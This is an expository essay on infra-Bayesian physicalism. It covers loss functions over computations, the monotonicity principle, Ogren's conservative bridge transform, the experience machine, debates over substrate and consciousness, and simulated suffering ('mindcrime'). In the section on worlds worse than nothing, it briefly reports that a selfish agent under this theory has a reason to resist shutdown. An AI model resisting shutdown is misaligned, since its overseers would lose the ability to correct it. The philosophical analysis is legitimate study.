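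The loss function of a selfish agent also has to refer to the agent's own source code. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants the universe to run its code on an input indicating that it is having a nice bath and eating tasty food. Two agents with this wish can have different loss functions because each refers to its own code, whereas two agents that care about Alice's happiness can have the same one. Kosoy and Appel use the same pattern of a minimum and a maximum for agents that want gliders or diamonds.

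### Adding losses instead of taking the smallest

The minimum in Definition 3.1 is optional. A reader asked Kosoy whether the loss function could add up values over all of space and time. Kosoy replied that space and time are the wrong things to add over, because they belong to the physical state. It matters whether the agent sees the red room, but not where. A sum over programs would be possible, but Kosoy and Appel used a minimum because it seemed "less 'extreme'" in some sense.

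The first column of the table above starts from a loss of 10 and subtracts 6 if R runs and 3 if G runs, which leaves 1 when both run. If the agent took the smaller of the two losses, the loss for both would be 4, the same as for red alone. An agent that adds would accept up to 3 in additional loss to open the door to the green room, while an agent that takes the minimum would accept none. The agent that adds always gains from another kind of experience it likes, so it has a reason to fill the universe with as many such kinds as possible. This is presumably what Kosoy meant by extreme. Whether the agent also gains from a second, identical run is a separate question.

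If the loss is a sum over programs, the monotonicity principle requires each program to lower it or leave it unchanged, so even a life of agony can't count against a world. Kosoy and Appel called Definition 3.1 "somewhat arbitrary", but they did not think the monotonicity principle was arbitrary.

### Worlds that are worse than nothing

The principle implies that the destruction of everything the agent cares about is always the worst outcome, and that creating an additional world with no causal connection to the first can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, this means that death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself never do harm. Kosoy and Appel noted that such an agent therefore has a reason to resist being shut down.

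Most people's values are different. Many would rather die than be tortured for years, and would rather a world of pure misery did not exist. When a reader asked how the theory could describe such people, Kosoy answered, "The short answer is, I don't know." About a year after publication, Kosoy still considered this problem the strongest objection to the theory. In the original post, Kosoy and Appel had offered four possible responses to it, roughly in order of plausibility.

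Their favourite explanation was that perfect physicalists obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution didn't need to make us that way, and people took centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically privileged. A theory of human values might then also need to account for which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. This may explain why people have such preferences, but it doesn't show that the preferences are mistaken. It also implies that the theory of value doesn't fit the only agents whose values we know well.

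Another possibility was that the formalism is flawed. Kosoy and Appel mentioned a "cheap" repair, keeping only the largest sets of manifest facts, but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

They also suggested that an apparent preference for death might really be a belief about death. No agent has died before, so it should give some probability to surviving. Suppose nothingness has a loss of 10, a miserable life 8 and a pleasant afterlife 0. If the agent gives the afterlife a probability p, death has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), so the agent prefers death to the miserable life when p is greater than 0.2. For torture with a loss of 9.9, any p above 0.01 is enough. This reproduces the preference but gets the reasons wrong, because someone who is certain that death is the end can still prefer it to torture, and would probably say that this certainty is part of death's appeal.

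The remaining response was to accept the principle and its odd consequences. Kosoy and Appel estimated how much harm this would do with a toy case in which an AI learns a user's loss function and acts on a monotone version of it. They argued informally that the results would usually be close to what the user wanted. The AI would choose wrongly if its only options were destroying everything and a future even worse than that, but by then something must already have gone badly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some terrible, though it would usually have no reason to. The exception they gave was an AI that serves several users, which might make a separate world for each, and Alice's might contain atrocities against Bob. Their argument addresses the practical danger but not the objection that the theory ranks some worlds in the wrong order.

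### The conservative bridge transform

Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), published in April 2025 with mathematics that Ogren credits to Kosoy, develops the repair into a full definition. Ogren calls the 2021 operation the liberal bridge transform and the new one the conservative bridge transform. It takes four steps:

1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions. A contribution is not maximal if the liberal transform also allows a different one that matches or exceeds it after some of its weight moves to larger sets α, with y and the physical state unchanged.
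3. Apply the replacement step to these with every function s from Γ to Γ, again discarding any weight that lands outside α, and collect the results.
4. Add all weighted averages and limits of the results, and then everything obtained by lowering their weights.

After the second step, the agent no longer suspects that unseen programs are running. In the door example, an agent that keeps the door shut sees no trace of what it would do in the green room. The liberal transform allows both α_R and its subset α_RG, but the conservative one keeps only α_R. The agent that dislikes green now expects a loss of 1 with the door shut and 6 with it open, so it raises its sore arm to keep the door shut.

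A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge by the best-off copy and could use the average or the worst-off one instead. An agent can also avoid running a simulation in which somebody suffers. It may use rough methods to learn that an experience would be unpleasant, as long as they do not determine the exact output of the program that simulates the experience.

Ogren defines a computationalist hypothesis as a belief about pairs (y, α) that meets the support condition and to which the replacement step adds nothing. Under such a belief, one can't be confident that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something computes the product. Applying the conservative transform and then removing the physical state always produces a computationalist hypothesis. Treating α as the physical state and applying the transform again leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so every computationalist hypothesis is the transform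 of some joint belief. This includes hypotheses in which certain programs are definitely not running, which the liberal transform can't produce.

Mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are themselves computationalist. Ogren also proves that if a computation runs only when a second, two-valued computation returns a particular result, the second must run in any case. For example, if the green door opens only when some program returns 0, the world runs that program even if the door stays shut. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes such properties as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

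The drawback, as in the dark screen example, is that learning more can change whether a program counts as running. If the memory chip in the sealed box stores the output of a program that an agent dislikes, the agent's estimate of the loss goes up when it looks inside, although the world is the same. The agent also has a reason not to work out what the program returns, because being certain of the output would make the program count as running.

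Ogren acknowledges a related problem, that fear of running harmful simulations could interfere with learning. One suggestion is to make the agent indifferent to such harm on a single trusted computer. This would restore some ability to learn, but only by exempting some suffering from the loss function, which the new transform was meant to avoid.

It is not yet clear how serious this drawback is. Kosoy and Appel expected the repair to harm learning but did not prove it. Ogren describes the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Several of the proofs about quantum mechanics also rely on monotonicity, and nobody had redone them for the new transform when Ogren wrote.

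## Translating ordinary values into values over computations

The agents in the red and green rooms cared only about their own experiences, so their loss functions could refer directly to their own source code. Someone who wants diamonds, or wants her friends to be well, cares about things outside her own code, and at first sight none of them is a program. Kosoy and Appel gave a recipe for turning such wishes into loss functions on pairs (y, α):

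1. Choose a theory in which the valued thing has a definition.
2. Write the theory's law of change as a program that takes one state and returns the next.
3. Count a history as real if the world instantiates the runs of this program that lead from each state in the history to the next, and base the loss on the real histories.

The agent doesn't have to believe the theory it chooses in the first step. Kosoy and Appel noted that the transition rule is part of the definition of a state, not a claim about physical reality. An agent that wants paperclips can define them using a simple mechanics of bent wire, and keep that definition as its theory of physics changes from particles to fields to strings.

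### One step of a small automaton

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each applying the same rule to the states of nearby cells. In one example, each cell in a row of black and white cells adopts the majority colour among itself and its two neighbours. Kosoy and Appel treat the rule applied to each possible input as a separate program, so this automaton has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 one-step programs.

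Suppose five adjacent cells start as B W B W W. The next colours of the two end cells depend on cells outside the five, but the middle three have everything they need:

| Cell | Colours of left neighbour, cell and right neighbour | New colour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | B W B | B |
| 3 | W B W | W |
| 4 | B W W | W |

This one-step history is real if the world instantiates the three computations in the table. In terms of manifest facts, every computational universe in α must return B for B W B and W for both W B W and B W W. The starting colours need no computation, so a history can begin from any row.

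In the next step, cell 3 has the neighbourhood B W W and stays white. Cell 4 already required the program that returns W for this neighbourhood. Programs have no location or date, so one instantiation is enough for both cells. Definition 3.3 also requires a two-step program, which takes the original five colours and returns W for cell 3 directly. The two-step history therefore needs four different programs.

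The definition must include the longer jumps because whatever an agent is certain of counts as manifest in every world. An agent that knows the majority rule is certain of all eight one-step outputs, so if the definition checked only single steps, every lawful history would count as real in every world. The result of a million steps on a large grid is much harder to predict, so the agent can still ask whether the world computes it.

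The world may compute only a fragment of a history. A fragment has to contain its own past, so one that includes cell 3 after two steps also includes the three cells it depended on after one step and all five starting cells. If ℓ assigns a loss to each complete history of the grid, the loss function is:

L(α) = min over real fragments h of (max over complete histories g that continue h of ℓ(g))

This is the selfish agent's formula, with real fragments in place of experienced histories.

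### Gliders

Kosoy and Appel's example was an agent that maximizes the number of gliders in Conway's Game of Life, an automaton on a square grid whose cells are alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell away diagonally after four steps. Each cell's next state depends on nine cells, which gives 2⁹ = 512 one-step programs. Its state after two steps depends on 25 cells, which gives about 34 million two-step programs.

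Suppose the loss starts at 10 and falls by 1 for each glider on the grid at step 100, down to a minimum of 0. If nothing in the world computes any part of the game, the worst complete history has no gliders, and the loss is 10. If a laptop then runs the game with a single glider, one would expect the loss to fall to 9.

The formula gives 0. A fragment can consist of separate pieces, as long as each piece contains its own past, and the programs do not record where on the grid they apply. So ten copies of the laptop's glider, placed far apart on an infinite grid, need no programs beyond those the laptop has already run. The fragment with ten gliders is therefore real, and it attains the minimum. Taken literally, Definition 3.3 gives this agent no reason to make a second glider. The definition works better for a goal that copying cannot achieve, such as one large pattern whose parts all affect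 each other.

Gliders also show how much the recipe depends on what the agent knows. It is easy to prove that a lone glider on an empty grid keeps moving forever. If an agent has worked this out and its hypotheses exclude every other result, the glider's whole path is manifest in every world, so for this agent knowing how gliders move is as good as having them.

### States the agent cannot see

Definition 3.2 applies the recipe to an agent that acts on something it can only partly observe. The definition uses a set of hidden states, the agent's actions, "nature's actions" for whatever the theory leaves open, a transition program, and a rule that determines what the agent observes in each state.

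For example, an agent might look after a plant in a sealed greenhouse. The plant is healthy or wilted, the agent waters it or doesn't, and the weather is hot or mild, so the transition program has eight possible inputs. The agent sees only a closed door, whatever the state of the plant. A history in which a healthy plant gets water on a hot day and stays healthy is real if three conditions hold. The world must run the agent's code up to that point, with the recorded actions as its outputs. The observations must be the ones the rule gives, in this case a closed door. The world must also instantiate the transition program on "healthy, watered, hot", and the output must be "healthy". The loss can then depend on the plant even though the agent never sees it.

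Kosoy and Appel also described a version in which the transition program does not take the agent's actions as input. The agent then influences the loss only through a link in its beliefs between what its own code returns and which transitions the world runs. This version suits a wish about something the agent is not part of, such as the welfare of people on another continent.

### Diamonds and the choice of theory

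The word "diamond" has a precise meaning only within a theory, and Kosoy and Appel suggested two theories that could supply one. In classical physics, one could define diamond by its physical and chemical properties, such as hardness. In non-relativistic quantum mechanics, one could define it by its molecular structure. The two definitions may apply to the same stones in our universe but to different ones in another, where some other substance might be just as hard and clear.

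Kosoy and Appel compared this with Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Putnam concluded that the liquid is not water. Kosoy and Appel didn't try to reach a similar conclusion about diamonds, because they regarded the choice of theory as a matter of definition. Two agents can therefore agree about which stones on Earth are diamonds and still want different things in other universes.

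An ordinary diamond can satisfy the recipe without any computer. Suppose the agent does not know what the transition program returns for an arrangement of carbon atoms but is confident that real carbon behaves as the program specifies. The diamond would then look different if the output were different, so it instantiates the program, just as the bed of bulbs instantiates 7 × 9.

But real matter may fit the defining theory only roughly. If the program returns positions to ten decimal places and real atoms deviate from them at the fourth, the stone does not encode the exact output, and its history isn't real. It helps if the defining theory is incomplete, as Kosoy and Appel expected, because it can then allow a range of next states, with one of nature's actions for each.

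The test becomes uninformative, however, if the theory allows too much. In the extreme case, the theory allows anything, so nature's action specifies the next state and the program returns it. The agent knows in advance what such a program returns, so a history full of diamonds would be real in every world. The theory must be loose enough to fit real stones but strict enough that the agent can't predict every output. Kosoy and Appel described the diamond case only informally, and a reader asked what evidence there was that incomplete models could turn rough physics into loss functions.

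They left open what to do if the defining theory is stochastic, meaning that it gives only probabilities for what happens next. Suppose each of a thousand diamonds has a one in two chance of surviving the year. If nature's actions decide which survive, and the world computes the history in which all thousand do, that history is as real as a typical one. The minimum will then select it, and the probabilities no longer play any role. If the program instead returns the probabilities themselves, the world computes a table of chances, and nothing determines how many diamonds there are.

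To handle an agent that acts at random, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* moves the source of randomness, such as a quantum coin, into the environment. That doesn't solve the problem for diamonds, because the randomness there is already in the environment.

### People and societies

Kosoy and Appel thought human preferences were not very different from a wish for diamonds. We define most of what we value in terms of people and their interactions, so a human loss function could be based on a "theory of people" implicit in the brain. Kosoy suggested to Filan that a society is also a computation, made up of people and their interactions, and that an agent can want the universe to run one kind of society rather than another.

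The program has to include the interactions. Suppose Ann believes she is talking to her friend Ben, but she is hearing a recording of an actor reading a script. Ann's program runs on the same inputs as in a real conversation. Ben's does not run, because the recording would be the same whatever his program returned. A loss function can distinguish the two cases if it refers to a joint program, in which each friend's words are the other's input, but not if it refers only to Ann's program.

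The recipe assumes that someone can write such a program, but nobody has a theory of people precise enough to do so. Nate Soares raised a more general doubt in an exchange with Kosoy. He regarded infra-Bayesian physicalism as a plausible guess that gives consistent answers, but he did not see how to use it to resolve confusions he already had, such as whether he switches to a different algorithm when he drinks alcohol. He could follow the mathematics but could not arrive at it from his own intuitions about when a physical process reflects a logical procedure. He was also unconvinced that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

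Kosoy replied that they judge a philosophical claim by whether it leads to an elegant and coherent mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements and fits other theories we trust. Kosoy considers a claim's ability to explain intuitions useful evidence, but noisy because of human psychology. This is a reasonable defence of the formalism as a theory of ideal agents, but it does not help someone write down a loss function for her friend's welfare, because she has to decide whether her friend, after three drinks, is still running the program she cares about.

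### What the loss function cannot distinguish

The loss function doesn't take the physical state as an argument, so two possibilities with the same y and α have the same loss, however different their physics. An agent with this kind of loss function therefore can't prefer a physical diamond to a simulated one merely because it is physical. René Magritte wrote "This is not a pipe" under his painting of a pipe, but Kosoy told Filan that on the computationalist view "this is actually a pipe".

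Filan asked whether an agent could want chairs if the world is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy answered that in some sense it could not. The agent can come close by wanting sofas whenever the world runs the computations of quantum mechanics, since those computations may be among the manifest facts. But a classical world that simulates quantum mechanics would also run them, and the agent cannot require quantum physics to be fundamental.

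The same reasoning applies to Filan's earlier pair, a quantum world that simulates a classical one and a classical world that simulates a quantum one. The agent has to be indifferent between them only if their computational facts are the same, which these descriptions do not guarantee. A general quantum state of 50 particles with two levels each takes 2⁵⁰ numbers to describe, about a million billion. A classical computer that tracks them all would have to be enormous, and its parts would run computations of their own that the agent could care about.

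A simulated diamond is rarely a substitute for a physical one in practice. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, it doesn't matter to the agent whether a person runs in a brain or on a supercomputer under Siberia, except insofar as this affects which other computations run. A simulated diamond can't cut glass in a physical workshop, and simulated bread can't feed anyone outside the simulation.

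Kosoy said that people may find this indifference objectionable or liberating. It is liberating because it removes the worry that our own world might be a simulation. If we turned out to be running inside some deeper layer of physics, Kosoy saw no reason to care less about trees and happy people. Many people would agree with that without having to accept the whole view. They may still refuse to exchange a forest for a simulation of it, because then they would have an unsimulated forest to keep, which they would not have if the forest had been simulated all along.

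### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He thought we would have reasons to refuse, because we want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

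*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes a similar case, in which the world instantiates your brain's exact response to being kissed by a tall, strong man in a thunderstorm. In layman's terms, you have then been kissed, but a footnote adds that this does not imply that any such man has experienced kissing you. An agent that cares only about its own experiences has no reason to want him to exist, and it would enter Nozick's experience machine without regret.

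An agent that cares about hidden states would first ask how the machine works. Suppose it promises a mountain climb with a friend. One machine plays a fixed script into the brain. The climber's next sensation arrives whatever she decides, and nothing computes the mountain or the friend. Another machine computes the rock, the weather and the friend's mind, and feeds the climber's decisions into all of them. A loss function over the joint computation can assign a high loss to the script and a low one to the full simulation. (This assumes that a simulated friend can have experiences, which Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts.)

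This accounts for much of Nozick's resistance. In the full simulation, the climber does something, because her choices determine what happens next, and she can be brave, or be considerate towards someone who responds. Nozick's wish for contact with a deeper reality is harder to include. If its version of the theory allows unwanted computations, the agent could want surroundings that nobody designed and count the engineers' design work against a world. But it can't want the mountain to belong to the most basic level of reality, so the theory can't express the value of anyone who would refuse even the full simulation for that reason.

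David Chalmers argued in *Reality+* (2022) that the reasons for refusing Nozick's experience machine are weaker than Nozick thought. On his view, virtual realism, virtual objects are real digital objects, made of patterns of bits, that can affect each other and us. Chalmers also noted that Nozick's machine follows a programme fixed in advance, whereas people in a virtual world make real choices. To the objection that virtual surroundings are artificial, he replied that cities are too, and many people live good lives in them.

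If Chalmers is right, nobody can reject a simulated mountain on the grounds that nothing is there. But a computationalist about value also has to claim that what a thing is made of never adds to its value. A forged painting is a real object with causal powers too, and buyers still care who painted it. Chalmers accepted that some virtual things are not genuine examples of what they imitate, such as a virtual cat in a present-day headset, which is not a cat. His argument supports computationalism more strongly for someone who has lived her whole life in a complete simulation, because the things she has always called cats and mountains are digital.

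### Rings and forests

People also value particular objects. A widow may refuse to exchange her wedding ring for a perfect duplicate, even though the two would behave identically from then on. The recipe can represent this preference because it assigns losses to whole histories. Her husband wore the original for forty years, while a jeweller made the duplicate last week. A loss function over a computation that includes those forty years can assign a lower loss to keeping the original.

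The theory gives the widow no way to care more about her own ring than about the ring in a second run of the whole history. If a computer simulated the marriage, the ring and the widow in full detail, the simulated ring would have the right past too. She may not mind, since she would never have to choose between them. But if someone offered to destroy her ring because a complete simulation of its history was running elsewhere, the theory would give her no reason to object except the effect on other computations, including her own grief.

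Wilderness is a similar case. Robert Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), compared a landscape restored after mining to a forged work of art. He argued that even a perfect restoration lacks something of value because people made it, whereas the original arose naturally. A computationalist can agree if she values the computation that includes the forest's long growth. A replanted copy has the wrong history, and a forest in a video game is missing even more of the computation, since the game computes how the leaves look from the player's position but nothing about the fungi in the soil. As long as nobody can simulate a forest in full, she has the same practical reasons as Elliot to protect the physical one.

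A person's ordinary value for a forest and its translation into a value over computations would differ if someone could simulate the forest completely, including its soil, its animals and the history that produced them. Enlarging the computation she values does not help, because a simulation could include whatever she adds. If she wants the forest not to be a simulation, she has to give up either that wish or the computationalist theory of value.

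## Functionalism and the objection from substrate

Most people could give up their preference for an unsimulated forest over a simulated one without much regret. They would find it harder to be indifferent between a living friend and a simulation that runs the same computations, because the simulation might feel nothing. Anyone who values people for their experiences therefore has to ask whether running the right computation is enough to have an experience.

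### Whether the theory needs a view of consciousness

Suppose a life matters only because of how it feels, and only living tissue can feel. A computer could then run the program that a happy person's brain runs, and nobody would be happy. Two worlds could run the same computations with the same outputs, although one was full of joy and nobody in the other felt anything. Computationalism about value would rank them equally, so on these assumptions it would be false.

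Doubt about whether silicon can feel is also hard to represent. Suppose Ann assigns a loss of 10 to a living person's agony, and thinks a silicon machine running the same program is equally likely to feel all of it or none of it. Her expected loss for the machine is 5. But a loss function on pairs (y, α) must assign the same loss to the person's agony and the machine's run, unless they differ in some other computation. Ann can't express her doubt as uncertainty about physics either, because losses don't depend on the physical state.

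Kosoy and Appel's formal definitions do not use the concept of consciousness. An agent that wants gliders has consistent preferences even if no program has felt anything, and the selfish agent's "experienced" histories are defined as those on which the world runs the agent's code.

Computationalism about value doesn't require a view of consciousness if it is only a theory of what an ideal agent could want. To describe what most people want, it also has to assume that the computational facts determine who feels what. This assumption is weaker than functionalism, which says that pain is a causal role. It requires only that the same computations always come with the same pains.

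### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defended the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a conscious being has exactly similar experiences. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. A functional organization consists of a set of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which those states and the system's inputs determine its next states and its outputs. It is fine-grained enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thought the level of neurons is probably fine-grained enough for the brain.

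His main argument starts from the opposite assumption and tries to derive something unbelievable:

1. Suppose a silicon system called Robot has the same organization as Chalmers's brain but no experience.
2. Replace one of Chalmers's neurons with a chip that does the same local job. Tiny converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and turn the chip's results back again.
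3. Replace the neighbouring neurons. Adjacent chips can exchange digital signals directly, so only the edge of the silicon region needs converters. Continue until no neurons are left and the system is a copy of Robot. The organization, and therefore the behaviour, stays the same throughout.
4. Experience is present at the start and absent at the end, so it either vanishes at a single step or fades.
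5. If it vanishes at a single step, one neuron, or even a few molecules, can switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law contains such a jump.
6. If it fades, there is a system halfway along, called Joe. At a basketball game Joe sees pale pink where Chalmers would see bright red, and feels a twinge where Chalmers would have a throbbing headache. Yet Joe says that the uniforms are bright red and that his head is throbbing, and as far as his mental processes go, he believes it.
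7. Joe is conscious and perfectly rational, but he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers found this much less plausible than the alternative, which is that Robot was conscious all along.

Critics reject the premise behind the last step, that a rational being whose mental processes are unimpaired can't be massively wrong about its own experience. Chalmers knew that some blind patients insist they can see, but he replied that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Ned Block denied this, on the grounds that the processes Joe uses to examine his own experience are misfiring badly, which is an impairment. Chalmers counted these processes as healthy because they have the normal organization, but the dispute is over whether normal organization is enough. Mogensen accepted that the argument has this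 weakness, though he found Joe's situation so bizarre that he expected somebody to repair the argument.

John Searle, who thought that consciousness depends on the brain's biology, had imagined a different outcome. As the chips go in, the patient realizes that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but she hears her own voice saying that she sees a red object. Chalmers answered that her brain has no room for this horrified thought, because her remaining neurons do what they always did and the chips do what the lost neurons did. This reply seems right, unless beliefs can change while the activity in the brain's circuits stays the same.

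A companion argument concerns duplicates whose experiences differ from ours instead of being absent. If Chalmers sees red and his silicon duplicate sees blue, then two systems in the series differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. A surgeon could install the silicon version of that tenth in Chalmers's head, with a switch between it and the original. Each flip would change the colour he experiences without his noticing. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, did not find this absurd, because introspection could easily miss a real change if the front of the brain received exactly the same input back. Chalmers now considers the fading argument the stronger of the two.

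Mogensen also resisted that argument without accepting that Joe is mistaken. Suppose an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and has to occur in neural tissue, much as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is one of *brain* activity. Halfway along, there is no fact about whether Joe has the full, vivid experience or none at all, though he definitely doesn't have a pale one. So no single chip switches his experience off, and Joe isn't seeing pink while believing that he sees red. This response assumes that consciousness has vague boundaries and that experiences are patterns of the whole brain. Mogensen called both assumptions controversial.

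The replacement argument makes it harder to hold that material matters, but it doesn't refute the view. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't establish computationalism about value. Chalmers defended a law of nature connecting functional organization with experience, and accepted that an unconscious duplicate is at least logically possible. An agent that considers many hypotheses about physics might give weight to one in which different laws connect matter with experience, and computationalism about value would require its loss function to treat a silicon duplicate the same way under that hypothesis too.

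His principle also concerns how components affect one another, whereas the bridge transform depends only on whether the world encodes an output. A program that returns only Joe's next remark could be instantiated without anything resembling the organization of his brain. A loss function meant to track Joe's experience should therefore refer to programs that return the successive states of his brain.

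### Storms and living cells

Searle also pointed out that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth generalized this point in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2025). According to Seth, a simulation of something is guaranteed to be a real instance of it only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation is not sufficient for rain, because rain requires water.

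A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a forum reply to Seth, answered that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. Seth's rule allows for this, because adding is a computation. The comparison with rain therefore can't show that simulated pain isn't pain, because it leaves open whether pain is more like rain or more like adding. Replying that the storm would feel wet to a person inside the simulation doesn't help either, because, as Seth noted, it assumes that a simulated person can feel anything.

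Definitions can't settle the question either. Ann can't choose whether a machine is in agony the way an agent may choose what it means by "diamond". Seth assumed that there is a fact about whether something is conscious, and if he is right, choosing a different loss function can't change that fact.

Seth's case against conscious computers rests mostly on the difficulty of separating what brain cells do from what they are. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, passes freely through cell membranes. Following the philosopher Rosa Cao, Seth argued that a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an infeasible number of places. There is also evidence that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, so even their electrical signals serve their metabolism. Seth also cited the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argued that metabolism,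 electromagnetic fields and fine differences in timing all affect neural activity. If so, a brain with silicon parts would work differently inside and eventually behave differently.

This is an objection to the second step of the replacement argument, because it implies that no chip can do quite the same job as a neuron. Chalmers had already answered that if silicon can't duplicate the organization of a brain, his principle doesn't apply to any silicon system and could still be true. Mogensen makes the same point about Godfrey-Smith and Cao, who could accept that anything organized exactly like a brain would be conscious and still deny that anything except living tissue could be organized that way.

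Seth went further and defended biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Unlike a computer, a living cell keeps rebuilding its own parts and the boundary around them. On Seth's account, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions. Signals from inside the body help it keep the body alive, and moods and emotions are how this regulation feels. He held that a single cell also maintains itself by reducing prediction errors, and so he saw experience, prediction and staying alive as continuous. He allowed that living matter not based on carbon might also be conscious.

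In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, one of the published commentaries, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomed Seth's conclusion but rejected his argument from prediction. A male funnel-web spider can live for many years in his den, where little surprises him, but he has to leave it and face great uncertainty to mate. A coral releases its eggs and sperm into the sea and never finds out whether the timing was good, so good timing doesn't make its later sensations more predictable. If action doesn't generally serve prediction, prediction can't be what connects mind with life. Seth's explanation of why life matters depends on the claim about prediction, though his doubts about silicon don't.

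In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith tried to explain experience as arising from thought processes that are part of the activity of staying alive. He returned to the role of biology in a talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, where he also tried to show that some common arguments for rival views are bad. In a 2026 essay, he argued that studies of animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation. He emphasized the physical makeup of nervous systems, including the electrical oscillations that move across cell membranes, and concluded that copying a brain's abstract organization in silicon would not be enough for consciousness.

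### Replies to the biological view

Several replies to Seth question whether consciousness requires life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers biological naturalism indispensable to a balanced science of machine consciousness, but suspects that most of the properties Seth discusses are not unique to living systems. If a nonliving machine could also have them, they support a view about those properties rather than about life. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and to unexpected abilities in very simple systems. It concludes that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious.

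In *Consciousness Is Not Computation*, a reply to Seth and Godfrey-Smith, Ruffini argues that they use the word "computation" too narrowly. On Ruffini's definition, one system computes another if simplified descriptions of the two change over time in exactly the same way. A computer that simulates the ocean and the ocean itself therefore compute each other. Brain waves are also computations under this definition, so it no longer makes sense to contrast biology with computation, and the question becomes which computations matter.

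This leaves part of the disagreement unresolved. If a digital simulation reproduces a brain's oscillations at the level of detail Ruffini has in mind, Godfrey-Smith can call the oscillations a computation and still deny that the simulation feels anything, because no electrical wave moves across any membrane. Ruffini himself allows that the material affects which computations are feasible and shapes the character of any resulting experience.

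But a computationalist about value can use Ruffini's point. Ann's loss function can refer to a program that includes the spread of nitric oxide, the oscillations and the chemistry of every cell, rather than one that treats her friend's neurons as simple switches. A chip that copied only the neurons' signals would not instantiate that program, so Ann would not count it as her friend. She can therefore accept nearly everything that Seth, Cao and Godfrey-Smith have argued about how much detail a replacement brain would need.

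Ann can't accept that the material matters once every detail of the computation is in place. Seth distinguished several ways consciousness might depend on its material. It might be a computation that only living systems can carry out. Ann can accept this if nothing else can produce the right outputs, because then nothing else will instantiate the program. But consciousness might instead depend on continuous fields or exact timing, which Seth thought a digital computer could only approximate, or on some intrinsic property of living matter. A large enough digital computer could then encode the same outputs as the brain, to whatever precision the program specifies, without feeling anything. Ann's loss function would still count it as her friend. A convinced biological naturalist who cares about experience should therefore reject computationalism about value, however detailed the computations.

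### Simulations inside an agent's own reasoning

If the material a program runs on is irrelevant, so is its location. Suppose an agent predicts how Ben would react to a threat by simulating his brain in full detail while it plans. The agent's memory is part of the physical world, and it now encodes what Ben's program returns when someone threatens him. That program has therefore run, just as it would have if someone had threatened Ben in the street. If simulated people can suffer, the agent has frightened someone merely by thinking, whereas on Seth's view it has frightened nobody.

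Ogren calls this kind of harm "mindcrime" and claims that infra-Bayesian physicalism handles the problem by default. A physicalist agent would use rough methods instead of any simulation detailed enough to produce Ben's exact reaction.

The claim holds only for the later version of the theory, since under the 2021 transform an agent can't treat the running of a program as a harm. It also depends on the agent's loss function, which can count the simulated Ben but doesn't have to. An agent that wants only paperclips would simulate his terror whenever doing so got it more paperclips.

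An agent that does care about Ben faces a problem of precision. Suppose his program returns the state of his brain to ten decimal places, and the agent computes one of the numbers to only nine. Ten values remain possible for the last digit, so the program as a whole is not instantiated. But someone who thinks a simulation can suffer wouldn't expect its suffering to depend on that digit. The loss function could also penalize the program that returns nine digits, and the one that returns eight. But if it penalizes every rougher version, it eventually penalizes a program that returns only whether Ben is frightened, and then the agent can't learn even that without a penalty. The loss function therefore has to specify how much detail is enough for a person to be present. Neither version of the theory answers this question, and the dispute over neurons and nitric oxide is partly about the same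 question.

The test can also indicate harm where there may be none. For example, a program might simulate an hour of Ben's life and return only "yes" or "no", depending on whether he gives in to the threat. The agent might prove from a few facts about his character that the answer is "yes", without simulating any of the hour. The output is then manifest, so the program counts as instantiated, even though nothing has gone through the states of Ben's brain. Making the program return a complete record of those states largely avoids this problem, because a shortcut to the whole record is much less likely to exist.

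The agent might try to screen its simulations and run only the harmless ones, but Ogren's result about conditional computations limits how well this can work. If the agent runs a simulation only when a yes-or-no check finds it harmless, the check itself runs in every case. If the only exact check is to simulate Ben and see whether he suffers, the screening does the harm it was meant to prevent. The agent then has to rely on an approximate check that takes less computation, which will sometimes let a harmful simulation through.

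Even a perfect check would miss repetitions, because α does not record how many times a computation ran. If Ben has already been through exactly this fear, in the street or in an earlier simulation, running it again changes neither α nor the loss. An agent of this kind therefore has no reason to avoid an exact replay of suffering that has already happened, although it does have a reason to avoid causing new suffering in its simulations.

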